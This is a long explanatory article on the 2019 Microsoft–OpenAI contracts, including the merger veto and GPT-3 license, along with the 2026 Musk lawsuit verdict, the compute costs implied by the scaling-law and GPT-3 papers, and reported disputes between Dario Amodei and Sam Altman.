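Nadella testified that each of Microsoft's big deals with OpenAI had an investment part and a technology part. In 2019 these were separate contracts, and Gonzalez Rogers described both as undisputed facts in her January order.

Under the investment agreement, Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI LP. It received a convertible limited partnership interest (a stake it could later exchange for another kind) and a right to profits of up to $20 billion. This cap, which OpenAI had declined to disclose in July 2019, was 20 times Microsoft's investment, compared with 100 times for the first-round investors. GeekWire found that Microsoft also obtained an option to invest another $1 billion, which neither company had announced. The option let Microsoft see how the research went before deciding whether to invest more.

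A column in The Verge (2026) put the cap on Microsoft's gains at $500 billion. The judge's figure of $20 billion is more credible, partly because both sides accepted it and partly because it fits Hood's email better. Only a handful of companies were worth more than $500 billion in 2019, so the email's phrase "90% of public companies" would have been an odd way to describe that sum.

OpenAI's representative also testified that the cap for the whole partnership was "north of $250 billion," and that investors had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in the rest. The first-round investors and Microsoft account for only about $30 billion of that cap. Shares for employees and room for later investors may make up the difference, but the judge did not break the figure down. Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory," and Hood had told her colleagues something similar.

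A Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement covered the technology side of the deal. Microsoft promised to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and it became the only cloud supplier to both OpenAI LP and its parent nonprofit. Because the nonprofit also signed the contract, it could not have avoided the commitment to use Azure by moving research back from its for-profit arm.

Microsoft also received an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. The judge did not name the model, but it was presumably GPT-3, the only one that Microsoft is known to have licensed exclusively in this period. If so, the contract clarifies several points that the companies left vague in September 2020. The exclusivity was narrower than many critics feared, since it was limited to one model and had an end date. But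 for at least that year, the contract barred OpenAI from publishing GPT-3 as it had published GPT-2.

This makes a text that Altman sent Musk in October 2020 look incomplete. Musk had just complained publicly about the license. Altman replied that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars," and that Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise." He wrote that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 but kept the autonomy to release its work itself, for instance through the API. OpenAI did keep that autonomy for the API, but if GPT-3 was the model in the contract, OpenAI was not free to release it for anyone to download. Musk answered that OpenAI should avoid appearing hypocritical, and should at least change its name.

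When the 2019 contract became a trial exhibit, reporters focused mostly on its definition of AGI. The best evidence about the investors' voting rights is an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019.

### The power to block a merger

According to that memo, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions." GeekWire, which found the memo among the filings, reported that these included changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions of money to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The partnership agreement required these decisions to have the consent of a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors in OpenAI LP), weighted by contribution, and Microsoft's share was 85%.

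If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, the total was about $1.18 billion, and the other limited partners together contributed about $180 million. A majority required about $590 million, so Microsoft could block a merger on its own or approve one without anyone else's vote.

OpenAI could in theory have diluted Microsoft's stake by bringing in more investors, but ending Microsoft's majority would have taken more than $820 million of new money from others. That is several times what OpenAI had raised in its first round, and Microsoft could have responded by using its option to invest a second $1 billion. If no one else had added money, that investment would have raised Microsoft's share to about 92%.

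Microsoft could also pay its first billion in stages, as Nadella had said publicly. But the 85% in the memo makes sense only if the full billion counted toward Microsoft's votes. Even if votes had depended on the money paid so far, Microsoft would have gained its majority after paying about $180 million, which would have taken less than two years on an even ten-year schedule.

Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought Musk's lawyers were foolish to make an issue of these rights. By her figure, Microsoft had put in more than 90% of the initial investment and still did not control the board. (Her figure differs from the memo's, but the difference does not affect the vote.) Wetter testified that all limited partners had the same rights over major decisions. Lopatto concluded that Microsoft had less control than Musk had wanted, for more money. In 2017 Musk had asked for the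 right to appoint four directors.

Wetter was right about day-to-day control. Microsoft could not appoint OpenAI's chief executive, choose its research or force it to merge with anyone. Large investors also commonly ask for a veto over mergers, because a merger can wipe out their stake. But her point about equal rights is weaker, because votes were weighted by money and the other limited partners could not affect the result. The veto also mattered in practice, since Wetter testified that it covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a different kind of company and that OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent.

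### What the veto did to the merge-and-assist clause

Three months after OpenAI publicly said it was willing to merge at its investors' expense, it had drafted terms that would let one investor block a merger. Dario Amodei reportedly discovered this veto, which became part of the researchers' quarrel with Altman. The memo's date means that at least some people at OpenAI understood the terms a month before the announcement.

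The Charter promises only that OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, and OpenAI could have kept much of that promise without a merger. The table compares the main ways of helping a rival with what is publicly known about the 2019 terms.

| What OpenAI might do | Microsoft's vote needed? | Other obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge with the rival | Yes | Microsoft keeps its license |
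| Dissolve OpenAI LP | Yes | Investors lose their stakes |
| Stop training competing models | Apparently not | Loss of future income |
| Lend researchers or share safety research | Apparently not | None known |
| Hand over a copy of a model | Apparently not | For one model, Microsoft's year of exclusive commercial rights |
| Hand over computing power | Apparently not | Microsoft owned the machines |

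GeekWire gave examples of major decisions, not a full list, so the veto may have covered others. Investors often ask for a say over the sale of most of a company's assets, for example. If the agreement included that, OpenAI could not have avoided the veto by selling its models and code to a rival instead of the company itself.

On a literal reading, OpenAI could still have followed its Charter. Its board could have halted the competing work and sent its best researchers to help the other laboratory. Employees could also have resigned and joined that laboratory, and no investor could have prevented them.

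If OpenAI had stopped competing, it would still have had salaries to pay and investors to answer to, but much less to sell. Within a few months it would have had to merge, reorganize or close, and each of those needed Microsoft's vote. Even without refusing, Microsoft could have asked for something in return for its consent, such as a license to the rival's technology or a contract to supply its computing. If the rival was racing toward AGI, months of negotiation could have defeated the purpose of stepping aside.

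OpenAI's other legal protections might not have helped. OpenAI's directors had to put the mission before profit, and under a provision in the 2018 term sheet they owed duties only to the nonprofit. These rules did not require an investor to vote the same way, and a limited partner can usually vote in its own interest. OpenAI might have argued that Microsoft, by investing on those terms, had accepted that the mission came first and could not use its vote to defeat it, but no court has tested that argument.

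In 2019, the most likely rival for the merge-and-assist clause to apply to was Google's DeepMind, which Musk and Altman both regarded as far ahead. Microsoft invested because it feared Google. In that case, OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to approve a merger with the competitor Microsoft wanted OpenAI's help to catch.

However, OpenAI might never have asked Microsoft to approve a merger with DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever had written to Musk in 2017 that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. A board that thought this way could easily have ruled that DeepMind was not "value-aligned." The veto probably mattered more for a merger with a smaller, independent laboratory that OpenAI's safety researchers might trust. Microsoft would have had less reason to fear such a merger, but it could still have set conditions for its consent.

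### "We are effectively owning"

Soon after announcing the GPT-3 license, Microsoft's executives discussed how close they had come to owning OpenAI. Notes from an October 2020 meeting mention not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning." The judge added that the word missing after "owning" was "presumably" OpenAI. In the same notes, Nadella says Microsoft needs to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai."

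The notes are too fragmentary to prove much. GeekWire took them to be about the perception that Microsoft owned OpenAI, after Musk tweeted that Microsoft had "captured" the laboratory, but Gonzalez Rogers quoted the phrase as something the executives may have believed. On either reading, Nadella took the accusation seriously enough to raise it with colleagues. By then Microsoft held 85% of the investors' votes, a year's exclusive rights to a model and the contract for all of OpenAI's computing, so someone in the room could fairly use the word "effectively".

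Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. Events in November 2023 partly support him. OpenAI's board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, which an owner would be unlikely to allow. But within days Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and Altman had returned after asking Nadella and Scott which new directors they would accept. Microsoft had no formal right to choose directors, but it had influence because it could hire all of OpenAI's employees if they quit.

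### The trial and the verdict

Musk's central claim was that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and used them to build a business. He also claimed that Microsoft had knowingly helped them. In January Gonzalez Rogers let both claims go to trial. She said a jury could infer from Scott's 2018 email and the October 2020 notes that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing. Microsoft had evidence in its favor too, because OpenAI had assured it in each contract that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else.

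The judge also relied on Brockman's private notes from November 2017. He wrote that he could not say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. Brockman testified that the second remark was about removing Musk from the board, and Lopatto found the surrounding entries consistent with that. She was less convinced by his explanation of other lines about making money. Some of OpenAI's leaders wanted a for-profit company about twenty months before Microsoft invested, so Microsoft's money can't have first given them the idea.

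Altman rejected the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity." He said it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers tried to distance the company from the dispute by asking Brockman whether it had helped found OpenAI or create its for-profit arm, which it had not.

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to break up the for-profit company.

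On May 18, 2026, nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's case after less than two hours. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that they found he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

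Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*. He sued in August 2024, so the first claim was late if he had known enough to bring it before August 2021, and the second if he had known enough before August 2022. Microsoft's 2019 investment and the GPT-3 license both came before these dates. Musk argued that he had understood the truth only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. He testified that he had at first thought the Microsoft agreement did not violate OpenAI's mission, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026).

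Musk's own tweets made this hard to believe. Dechert, the law firm that represented Microsoft, credits them with showing that he had known about OpenAI's change long before the deadline. His September 2020 tweet, the best-known criticism of the GPT-3 license, became evidence against him.

Accounts differ on how the jury treated the claim against Microsoft. eWeek reported that jurors rejected it, too, as filed too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they never reached it, because they didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach once the breach claim itself had failed. Law360's version is more specific and fits the logic of the claims. Either way, the judge dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the rest.

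The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or whether Microsoft had known of any betrayal. It was also not asked whether the 2019 approval rights were compatible with the Charter, because Musk had based his claims on his donations and on what the founders had told him. The jury did not consider his antitrust claims, which Gonzalez Rogers had postponed to a second phase of the case.

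## What research papers show about the need for computing power

Microsoft's emails show why it wanted to invest in OpenAI, but OpenAI's reasons for wanting an investor of Microsoft's size are easier to find in two papers its researchers published in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured how much a language model improves when it is trained with more computing power. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for outsiders to work out how much computing power its training required.

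The papers came out in January and May 2020, after the July 2019 deal, so neither can have prompted it. They quantified a belief that some of their authors already held.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the largest about the size of GPT-2. They used up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied the model's size and internal shape, the amount of text and the computing power, and recorded the effect on a single score, the loss.

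A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text it did not see in training. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%.

The researchers found that loss falls as a power law in compute:

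L = (k / C)^0.05

In the formula L = kC^−0.05, L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant fitted to the data. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the model's typical probability for the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. Each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

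These returns were poor but predictable. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a laboratory could train models with little compute and extrapolate from their results to estimate what a model trained with far more would achieve. Better design did not seem to reduce the need for compute, at least within this type of model. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size. The researchers had no solid theory to explain these results.

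"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text.

Later researchers overturned that recommendation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute because it was trained on four times as much text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement mostly to Kaplan and colleagues studying small models and not counting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. A common rule drawn from Chinchilla is 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, instead of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

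The exponent has held up better, with some qualifications. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects measurements from other studies, several of them close to 0.05 and one, at large scale, about 0.03. The loss also has a minimum above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits which ignore this minimum badly underestimate the exponent, and that the true trend on a logarithmic plot is a curve. The 11% figure is therefore reasonably accurate within the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured, but a poor guide far beyond it. They themselves expected the trend to level off.

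OpenAI still needed to buy computing power after these corrections. The method used to train Chinchilla got more out of a given amount, but a laboratory that adopted it would still get better models by using more computing power.

### What GPT-3 took to train

GPT-3 was a test of the prediction. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and found that loss kept following the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. (Kaplan and colleagues had guessed that their law would fail at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of that.)

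The earlier paper had left open whether a lower loss would make a model more useful, and for GPT-3 it often did. GPT-3 scored 86% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, after seeing a few examples, compared with a previous record of 68%. But it was still weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

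- Operations: 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10²³.
- Speed: Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give OpenAI's own measurement for the V100, the Nvidia chip it used. Each chip managed 24.6 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its theoretical maximum. Ten thousand of them would manage 2.46 × 10¹⁷.
- Time: 3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 2.46 × 10¹⁷ = 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days.
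- Cost: 10,000 chips for 14.8 days is 3.56 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to $5.3 million.

The number of chips is less certain than the other figures. Patterson and colleagues took it from an Nvidia press release, while Brown and colleagues wrote only that they used "part of" a Microsoft cluster. With fewer chips the run would have taken longer, but the chip-hours and the cost would have been the same. The price matters more, because at $3 per chip-hour the cost would double to $10.7 million. That is still within the $4.6 million to $12 million that outsiders estimated in 2020.

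The GPT-3 training run cost $5.3 million, about 0.5% of Microsoft's $1 billion investment. OpenAI could have paid for it out of the roughly $100 million it had raised from its first investors, so it would not have needed Microsoft's money if it had only wanted to train GPT-3 once.

### Why one training run understates the need

Before the final training run, researchers train smaller models to choose a design, and some large runs fail. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates, partly from evidence about GPT-3 itself, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. That would put the cost of compute for developing GPT-3 at between $6 million and $21 million, not including the researchers' salaries and shares.

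The cost of training constrained OpenAI even at this scale. Brown and colleagues tried to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in their planned tests, but a bug left some in. They noticed only after GPT-3 was finished, and reported that the cost made it "not feasible to retrain the model." Instead, they measured the effect of the overlap and dropped the worst-affected tests.

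A laboratory also does research that never leads to a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The total was therefore about ten times the cost of the final runs. This ratio is much higher than Cottier and colleagues' range because it covers the whole company. OpenAI's ratio in 2020 may have been different.

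Serving users also takes computing power. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. After 900 billion tokens, serving GPT-3 would therefore have used as much compute as training it did. That is a month of service for 450,000 customers on OpenAI's $100 plan. Chips also tend to work less efficiently when they serve users than when they train a model. But those customers would have paid $45 million, so serving them, unlike research, could pay for itself.

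The next model would be the largest expense. GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-2. Another hundredfold increase, at the same price per chip-hour, would cost about $530 million for the final run, or between $640 million and $2.1 billion with development included. That run would take four years on the same 10,000 chips. A laboratory that acted on the scaling law would therefore have used up Microsoft's $1 billion within about one generation of models.

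GPT-4 ended up costing less than this. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final training run cost $40 million, but they counted only electricity and the value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it. They estimate that buying the hardware cost $800 million. Someone has to pay this before training starts. A cloud company can recover the money from other customers afterwards, but a laboratory with one large project at a time would find that much harder.

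OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which includes the computing to serve about a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about fifty times Microsoft's 2019 investment.

### The machine Microsoft built

Microsoft unveiled OpenAI's supercomputer at its developer conference in May 2020. It described a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft said the system was one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world, based on its own comparison with the public rankings.

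The network connecting the chips was as important as the number of chips. GPT-3's parameters fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten times the memory of one V100. Brown and colleagues therefore split the model across many chips, both between its layers and within them, and the chips had to exchange results constantly.

Altman said that OpenAI had asked itself, "If we could design our dream system, what would it look like?" and that Microsoft had then been able to build it. At the assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, renting all 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost $131 million, almost as much as OpenAI had received in cash donations since its founding. Training GPT-3 would occupy the machine for about two weeks, leaving the rest of the year for experiments, customers and later projects.

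Microsoft was also training large language models of its own, but the biggest had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

All this explains why OpenAI wanted a very large cloud company, but it does much less to explain why that company had to be Microsoft. Google, which had supplied OpenAI before, designed its own AI chips and rented them out. Patterson and colleagues found that Google's chips each averaged 45.6 trillion operations a second when training one of its language models, nearly twice the V100's speed on GPT-3. At that rate, 10,000 of them could have trained GPT-3 in eight days. Most of these researchers worked at Google, and they were comparing different models, so this estimate is only a rough guide. But Google also owned DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI most feared.

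### Who made the case for scale

Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote both papers. Two other future co-founders, Ben Mann and Jack Clark, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Both papers list each author's contributions.

| Later founder of Anthropic | Scaling-law paper | GPT-3 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Gave guidance throughout | Designed and led the research |
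| Jared Kaplan | Led the research with McCandlish | Predicted, with McCandlish, that a giant model would keep improving |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the research with Kaplan | Led the analysis of scaling |
| Tom Brown | Helped write the software for the models | Helped build the large models and run the experiments |
| Ben Mann | Not an author | Helped build the models and prepare the training text |
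| Jack Clark | Commented on drafts | Led the analysis of ethical impacts |

Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in an early 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. In it, he argued that clever new methods matter very little and that progress depends on about seven things. The first was raw compute. The others were the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that the system can keep getting better at, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. His argument covered AI in general, including robots and game-playing software.

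Amodei recalled this about eight years later, as the head of a company whose business depends on the idea. The date may be slightly off, because he said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. Either date is at least a year before the Microsoft deal. He was less certain than the title suggests. He told Patel that when he first saw language models scaling in 2019, he put the chance that it would lead to extremely powerful AI at about 50%.

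The papers and the interview are strong evidence that the departing group created much of OpenAI's need for very large computers. Its members measured the benefit of scale, predicted that it would continue, and then led the project that used Microsoft's cluster to prove it, so they were not advocates of small, cheap research who lost out to a commercial faction.

People who left OpenAI and people who stayed both wanted more computing power. Brown and colleagues credit Sutskever as an early advocate of scale, and he stayed when the others left. So did Alec Radford, who created GPT-1 and was an author of both papers. Altman and Brockman had been talking about billions of dollars a year since 2017.

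Authorship also doesn't show what the researchers thought of the contract. Someone can need 10,000 GPUs and still prefer to rent them from Google, or object to giving the supplier a veto over mergers and an exclusive license in return. Kaplan and colleagues did not discuss suppliers. When Brown and colleagues described how they trained GPT-3, they wrote only that Microsoft had provided the cluster. Reports that members of the group pushed for the deal come from insiders who spoke to journalists.

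## What insiders told reporters about the researchers' objections

The 2020 papers explain why the departing group wanted very large computers, but not what its members thought of the contract that supplied them. Almost everything publicly known about their views on the contract comes from people who talked to journalists, mostly anonymously. The main accounts are by Karen Hao, in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Keach Hagey, in The Wall Street Journal (March 2026), and Kevin Roose, in The Atlantic (September 2026). All three writers describe how Dario Amodei stopped trusting Altman, but they differ a good deal on how much Microsoft had to do with it.

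### Three accounts of the break

Hao presents the Microsoft deal as one of several grievances. In *Gods and Demons*, the tenth chapter of her book, she writes that Amodei objected to Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" and to his apparent compulsion to tell people what they wanted to hear, so that they found out too late that he had misled them. She traces these objections to a disagreement about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilization. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw conduct that might pass for ordinary salesmanship at another startup as a danger to humanity. The chapter includes no response from Altman.

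An Atlantic article that Hao adapted from her book drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* But the article was largely about the events around Altman's firing in 2023, and few of those interviewed can have known the Microsoft contract well in 2019. Hao writes that both camps "asserted a moral authority" to keep AI development in their own hands, so she is at least not partial to Anthropic.

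Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Her article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, does not mention Microsoft's investment or the GPT-3 license. She agrees that safety was a reason for the departure, but most of her story is about power and credit. Amodei was horrified by layoffs in 2017. He fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project and felt that Altman underplayed his contributions. When Brockman mentioned that he and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama, Amodei was angry that nobody had told him. Hagey quotes no formal reply from OpenAI, though she gives Brockman's view of several of these episodes.

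Hagey had sources in both companies and would probably have heard about the Microsoft terms if they had been the main cause of the split. Her not mentioning them is some evidence that they were not, but it is weak because she concentrated on details that other reporters had missed, and Hao had already written about the deal. Amodei himself has publicly denied that the deal caused the departure.

Roose has published the most about Microsoft. He interviewed more than 150 people for a forthcoming book, *The AGI Chronicles*, and obtained internal emails and chat logs. Two Chinese journalists' summaries of his Atlantic article describe the contract dispute in some detail: Long Yue (龙玥), in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, and QbitAI (量子位), in *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). Long writes that Amodei came to see Altman as a two-faced manipulator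 and began recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him, including the Microsoft negotiation. According to QbitAI, Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

### Access to OpenAI's technology

Members of the group reportedly came to think that Altman had promised Microsoft more of OpenAI's technology than they had realized, and that this could make it hard to hold back an unsafe model. Hao's remark about transparency is consistent with this complaint, but she does not say in the chapter what he had promised.

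Suppose OpenAI trains a new model and finds in testing that it can run convincing email frauds with almost no human help. If OpenAI has the only copy, it can keep the model in the laboratory for another year while its researchers look for a remedy. If a contract entitles Microsoft to a copy, OpenAI can still keep the model out of its own products, but Microsoft decides whether to put it in Word and Teams. Microsoft might well be careful, but its managers would have launch dates to meet, and OpenAI's safety researchers would have no authority over them.

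Whether this could have happened depends on what the contract required OpenAI to hand over. If OpenAI was free to decline any license, as Brockman said in 2019, it could have refused to license the fraudulent model. In that case, the researchers feared commercial pressure rather than a legal duty. Nadella's testimony seems to describe broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, but it is consistent with Brockman's statement if those rights began only when OpenAI chose to license something. The judge described a one-year license to a single model, which is much narrower than a claim on everything OpenAI made.

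So the court record does not support the worst version of the fear, but it is reasonable to worry that OpenAI would find it hard to tell its only large customer that a model wasn't ready.

In 2019, Amodei emailed colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might prove temporary because commercial pressure could later override it, QbitAI reports. The email is better evidence of what he thought then than anyone's recollection in 2026, but QbitAI's summary of it refers only to commercial pressure in general and does not mention Microsoft.

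### Amodei's condition on mergers

The objection best supported by the facts concerns the merge-and-assist clause. According to Long, Amodei pushed hard to preserve the clause while OpenAI was negotiating for the $1 billion. He insisted that Microsoft should have no power to veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, since being acquired was the most likely way for OpenAI to carry out its promise. QbitAI adds that he wanted this written into the contract, so that Microsoft could not stop OpenAI from joining a laboratory closer to AGI.

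He did not get it. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 confirms that Microsoft could block any merger. The memo became public through Musk's lawsuit, not through Amodei or anyone at Anthropic, so the evidence for the veto does not depend on anonymous insiders.

Amodei's condition was less demanding than it may seem, because investors in OpenAI's capped-profit company had already agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. The condition would have stopped Microsoft from using its vote to avoid a risk it had already accepted.

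Microsoft still had ordinary reasons to refuse. The Charter's conditions are so loose that an exception for mergers under it would have let OpenAI's board give away a company that held $1 billion of Microsoft's money, possibly to Google, based on the board's own forecast. A Microsoft lawyer might have accepted a narrower exception, such as one that applied only after outside experts had confirmed the forecast. Neither Long nor QbitAI mentions anyone proposing such a compromise.

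The clause may have been less hypothetical for Amodei than for his colleagues. Both summaries have him considering a move to DeepMind in 2019. Brockman and Sutskever feared DeepMind's chief executive, but someone prepared to work there might have seen a merger with it as a real possibility, and therefore seen a real cost in letting Microsoft block one. (This is an inference from his reported job plans. No one has published a statement by him naming DeepMind as a partner he had in mind.)

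### What Altman told him

The accounts conflict most on Altman's answer to this demand.

According to Long, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not agree to the condition. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given in because he was eager to close the deal or never raised the condition with Microsoft, and had then lied about it. According to QbitAI, Amodei says Altman first agreed to deal with the condition, then failed to get it into the contract, and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft.

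Both writers were summarizing the same article, so their versions may differ because of what each left out. Both could be parts of one story, in which Altman agreed to put the condition to Microsoft and came back to say that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei later concluded that Altman had never asked. If so, the dispute is over whether Altman asked. If he did and Microsoft refused, he told Amodei the truth, and Amodei's complaint is really that he signed anyway.

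A third version also circulates, in which Altman denied that the veto existed. Neither summary of Roose's article includes it. It is the most damaging of the three for Altman, because the June 2019 memo would show that his denial was false, unless he was speaking of an earlier draft. It would also have been a somewhat odd deception, since at least one other person at OpenAI had written the veto down and could have contradicted him. This version is also hard to reconcile with the one in which Microsoft refused the condition, because Altman could hardly explain that Microsoft insisted on a veto and later say there wasn't one. He might have said different things in different months, but then the accounts describe two conversations.

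Altman's failure to remember the argument about seven years later doesn't settle much, because it is neither a denial nor an admission. A chief executive might be expected to recall a fight with his research director over the largest investment in the company's history. But he and Amodei fought about so many things between 2018 and 2020 that he could have forgotten this one.

Some of those other fights affect how believable Amodei's suspicion is. In early 2018, Hagey reports, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did the job badly. Altman could technically have kept both promises, but Amodei felt they conflicted. In early 2020, Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him,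 saying another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

If these stories are accurate, Altman sometimes told people different things to get past a difficulty, and Amodei had reason to doubt him about Microsoft. The stories may also have made Amodei too quick to suspect a lie when Microsoft had simply refused. Neither summary of Roose's article gives the evidence that convinced Amodei.

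The Microsoft employees who negotiated the 2019 contract could best settle whether Altman had asked for an exception to the veto. An email or a marked-up draft would be even better evidence.

### GPT-3's customers and GPT-3's license

The departing group has no documented objection to the GPT-3 license itself. The closest is a quarrel over who else could use the model.

In 2020, while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 with a limited set of outside users, Amodei asked Altman for a list of the approved customers, and Altman sent him one. According to Long, Amodei later said he had discovered a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. QbitAI reports that Amodei was worried about misuse and suspected that managers had bypassed the internal review to sell access faster.

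The lists could differ for innocent reasons. A company that adds customers every week will have several lists, and the longer one might have included applicants who were still waiting to be admitted. Neither summary gives the length of either list, the names of the extra customers or a reply from Altman on this point. The episode is better evidence of how little Amodei trusted Altman by 2020 than of what Altman did.

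A second argument about access involved the rapper Kanye West. Altman met him in 2020 and suggested that he try GPT-3. Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI, kept West from getting access. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and Clark thought it too risky to give him a powerful model that was still in testing.

In both disputes, the group wanted OpenAI to control who used the model and for what. By that reasoning, the license should have worried them far more than West's test account. OpenAI could have cut West off at any time, but Microsoft had its own copy of the model and could build it into products without approval from OpenAI's reviewers for each one.

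The most likely reason there is no record of a complaint is that the license carried out a 2019 deal, so people who had already objected to those terms had little new to say when Microsoft announced it. They may also have been too busy preparing to leave, since the announcement came only about three months before their departure. Less obviously, parts of the license may have suited them. The exclusivity apparently ruled out a public release, and people who feared misuse may have preferred one large licensee to an unlimited number of anonymous ones. Reporters may also not have asked. All four explanations are guesses, and the lack of a recorded complaint doesn't show that the group approved.

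### A veto over releases

Before leaving, Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying. The most important, according to QbitAI, was that the safety team Amodei led have the power to stop OpenAI from launching new products. OpenAI did not accept.

Altman had a practical reason to refuse a safety veto, because OpenAI needed revenue to attract more capital and the veto would have let one executive's team cut off that revenue. Amodei wanted the veto because he thought managers would overturn any safety measure that got in the way of sales, so an advisory team would lose every important argument.

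The veto might not have solved the problem of Microsoft's access. If it covered launches but not licenses to partners, the safety team could have blocked a new version of OpenAI's own service while Microsoft sold a product built on the same model. And if OpenAI had already promised Microsoft a model, the team could have stopped the transfer only by making OpenAI break its contract.

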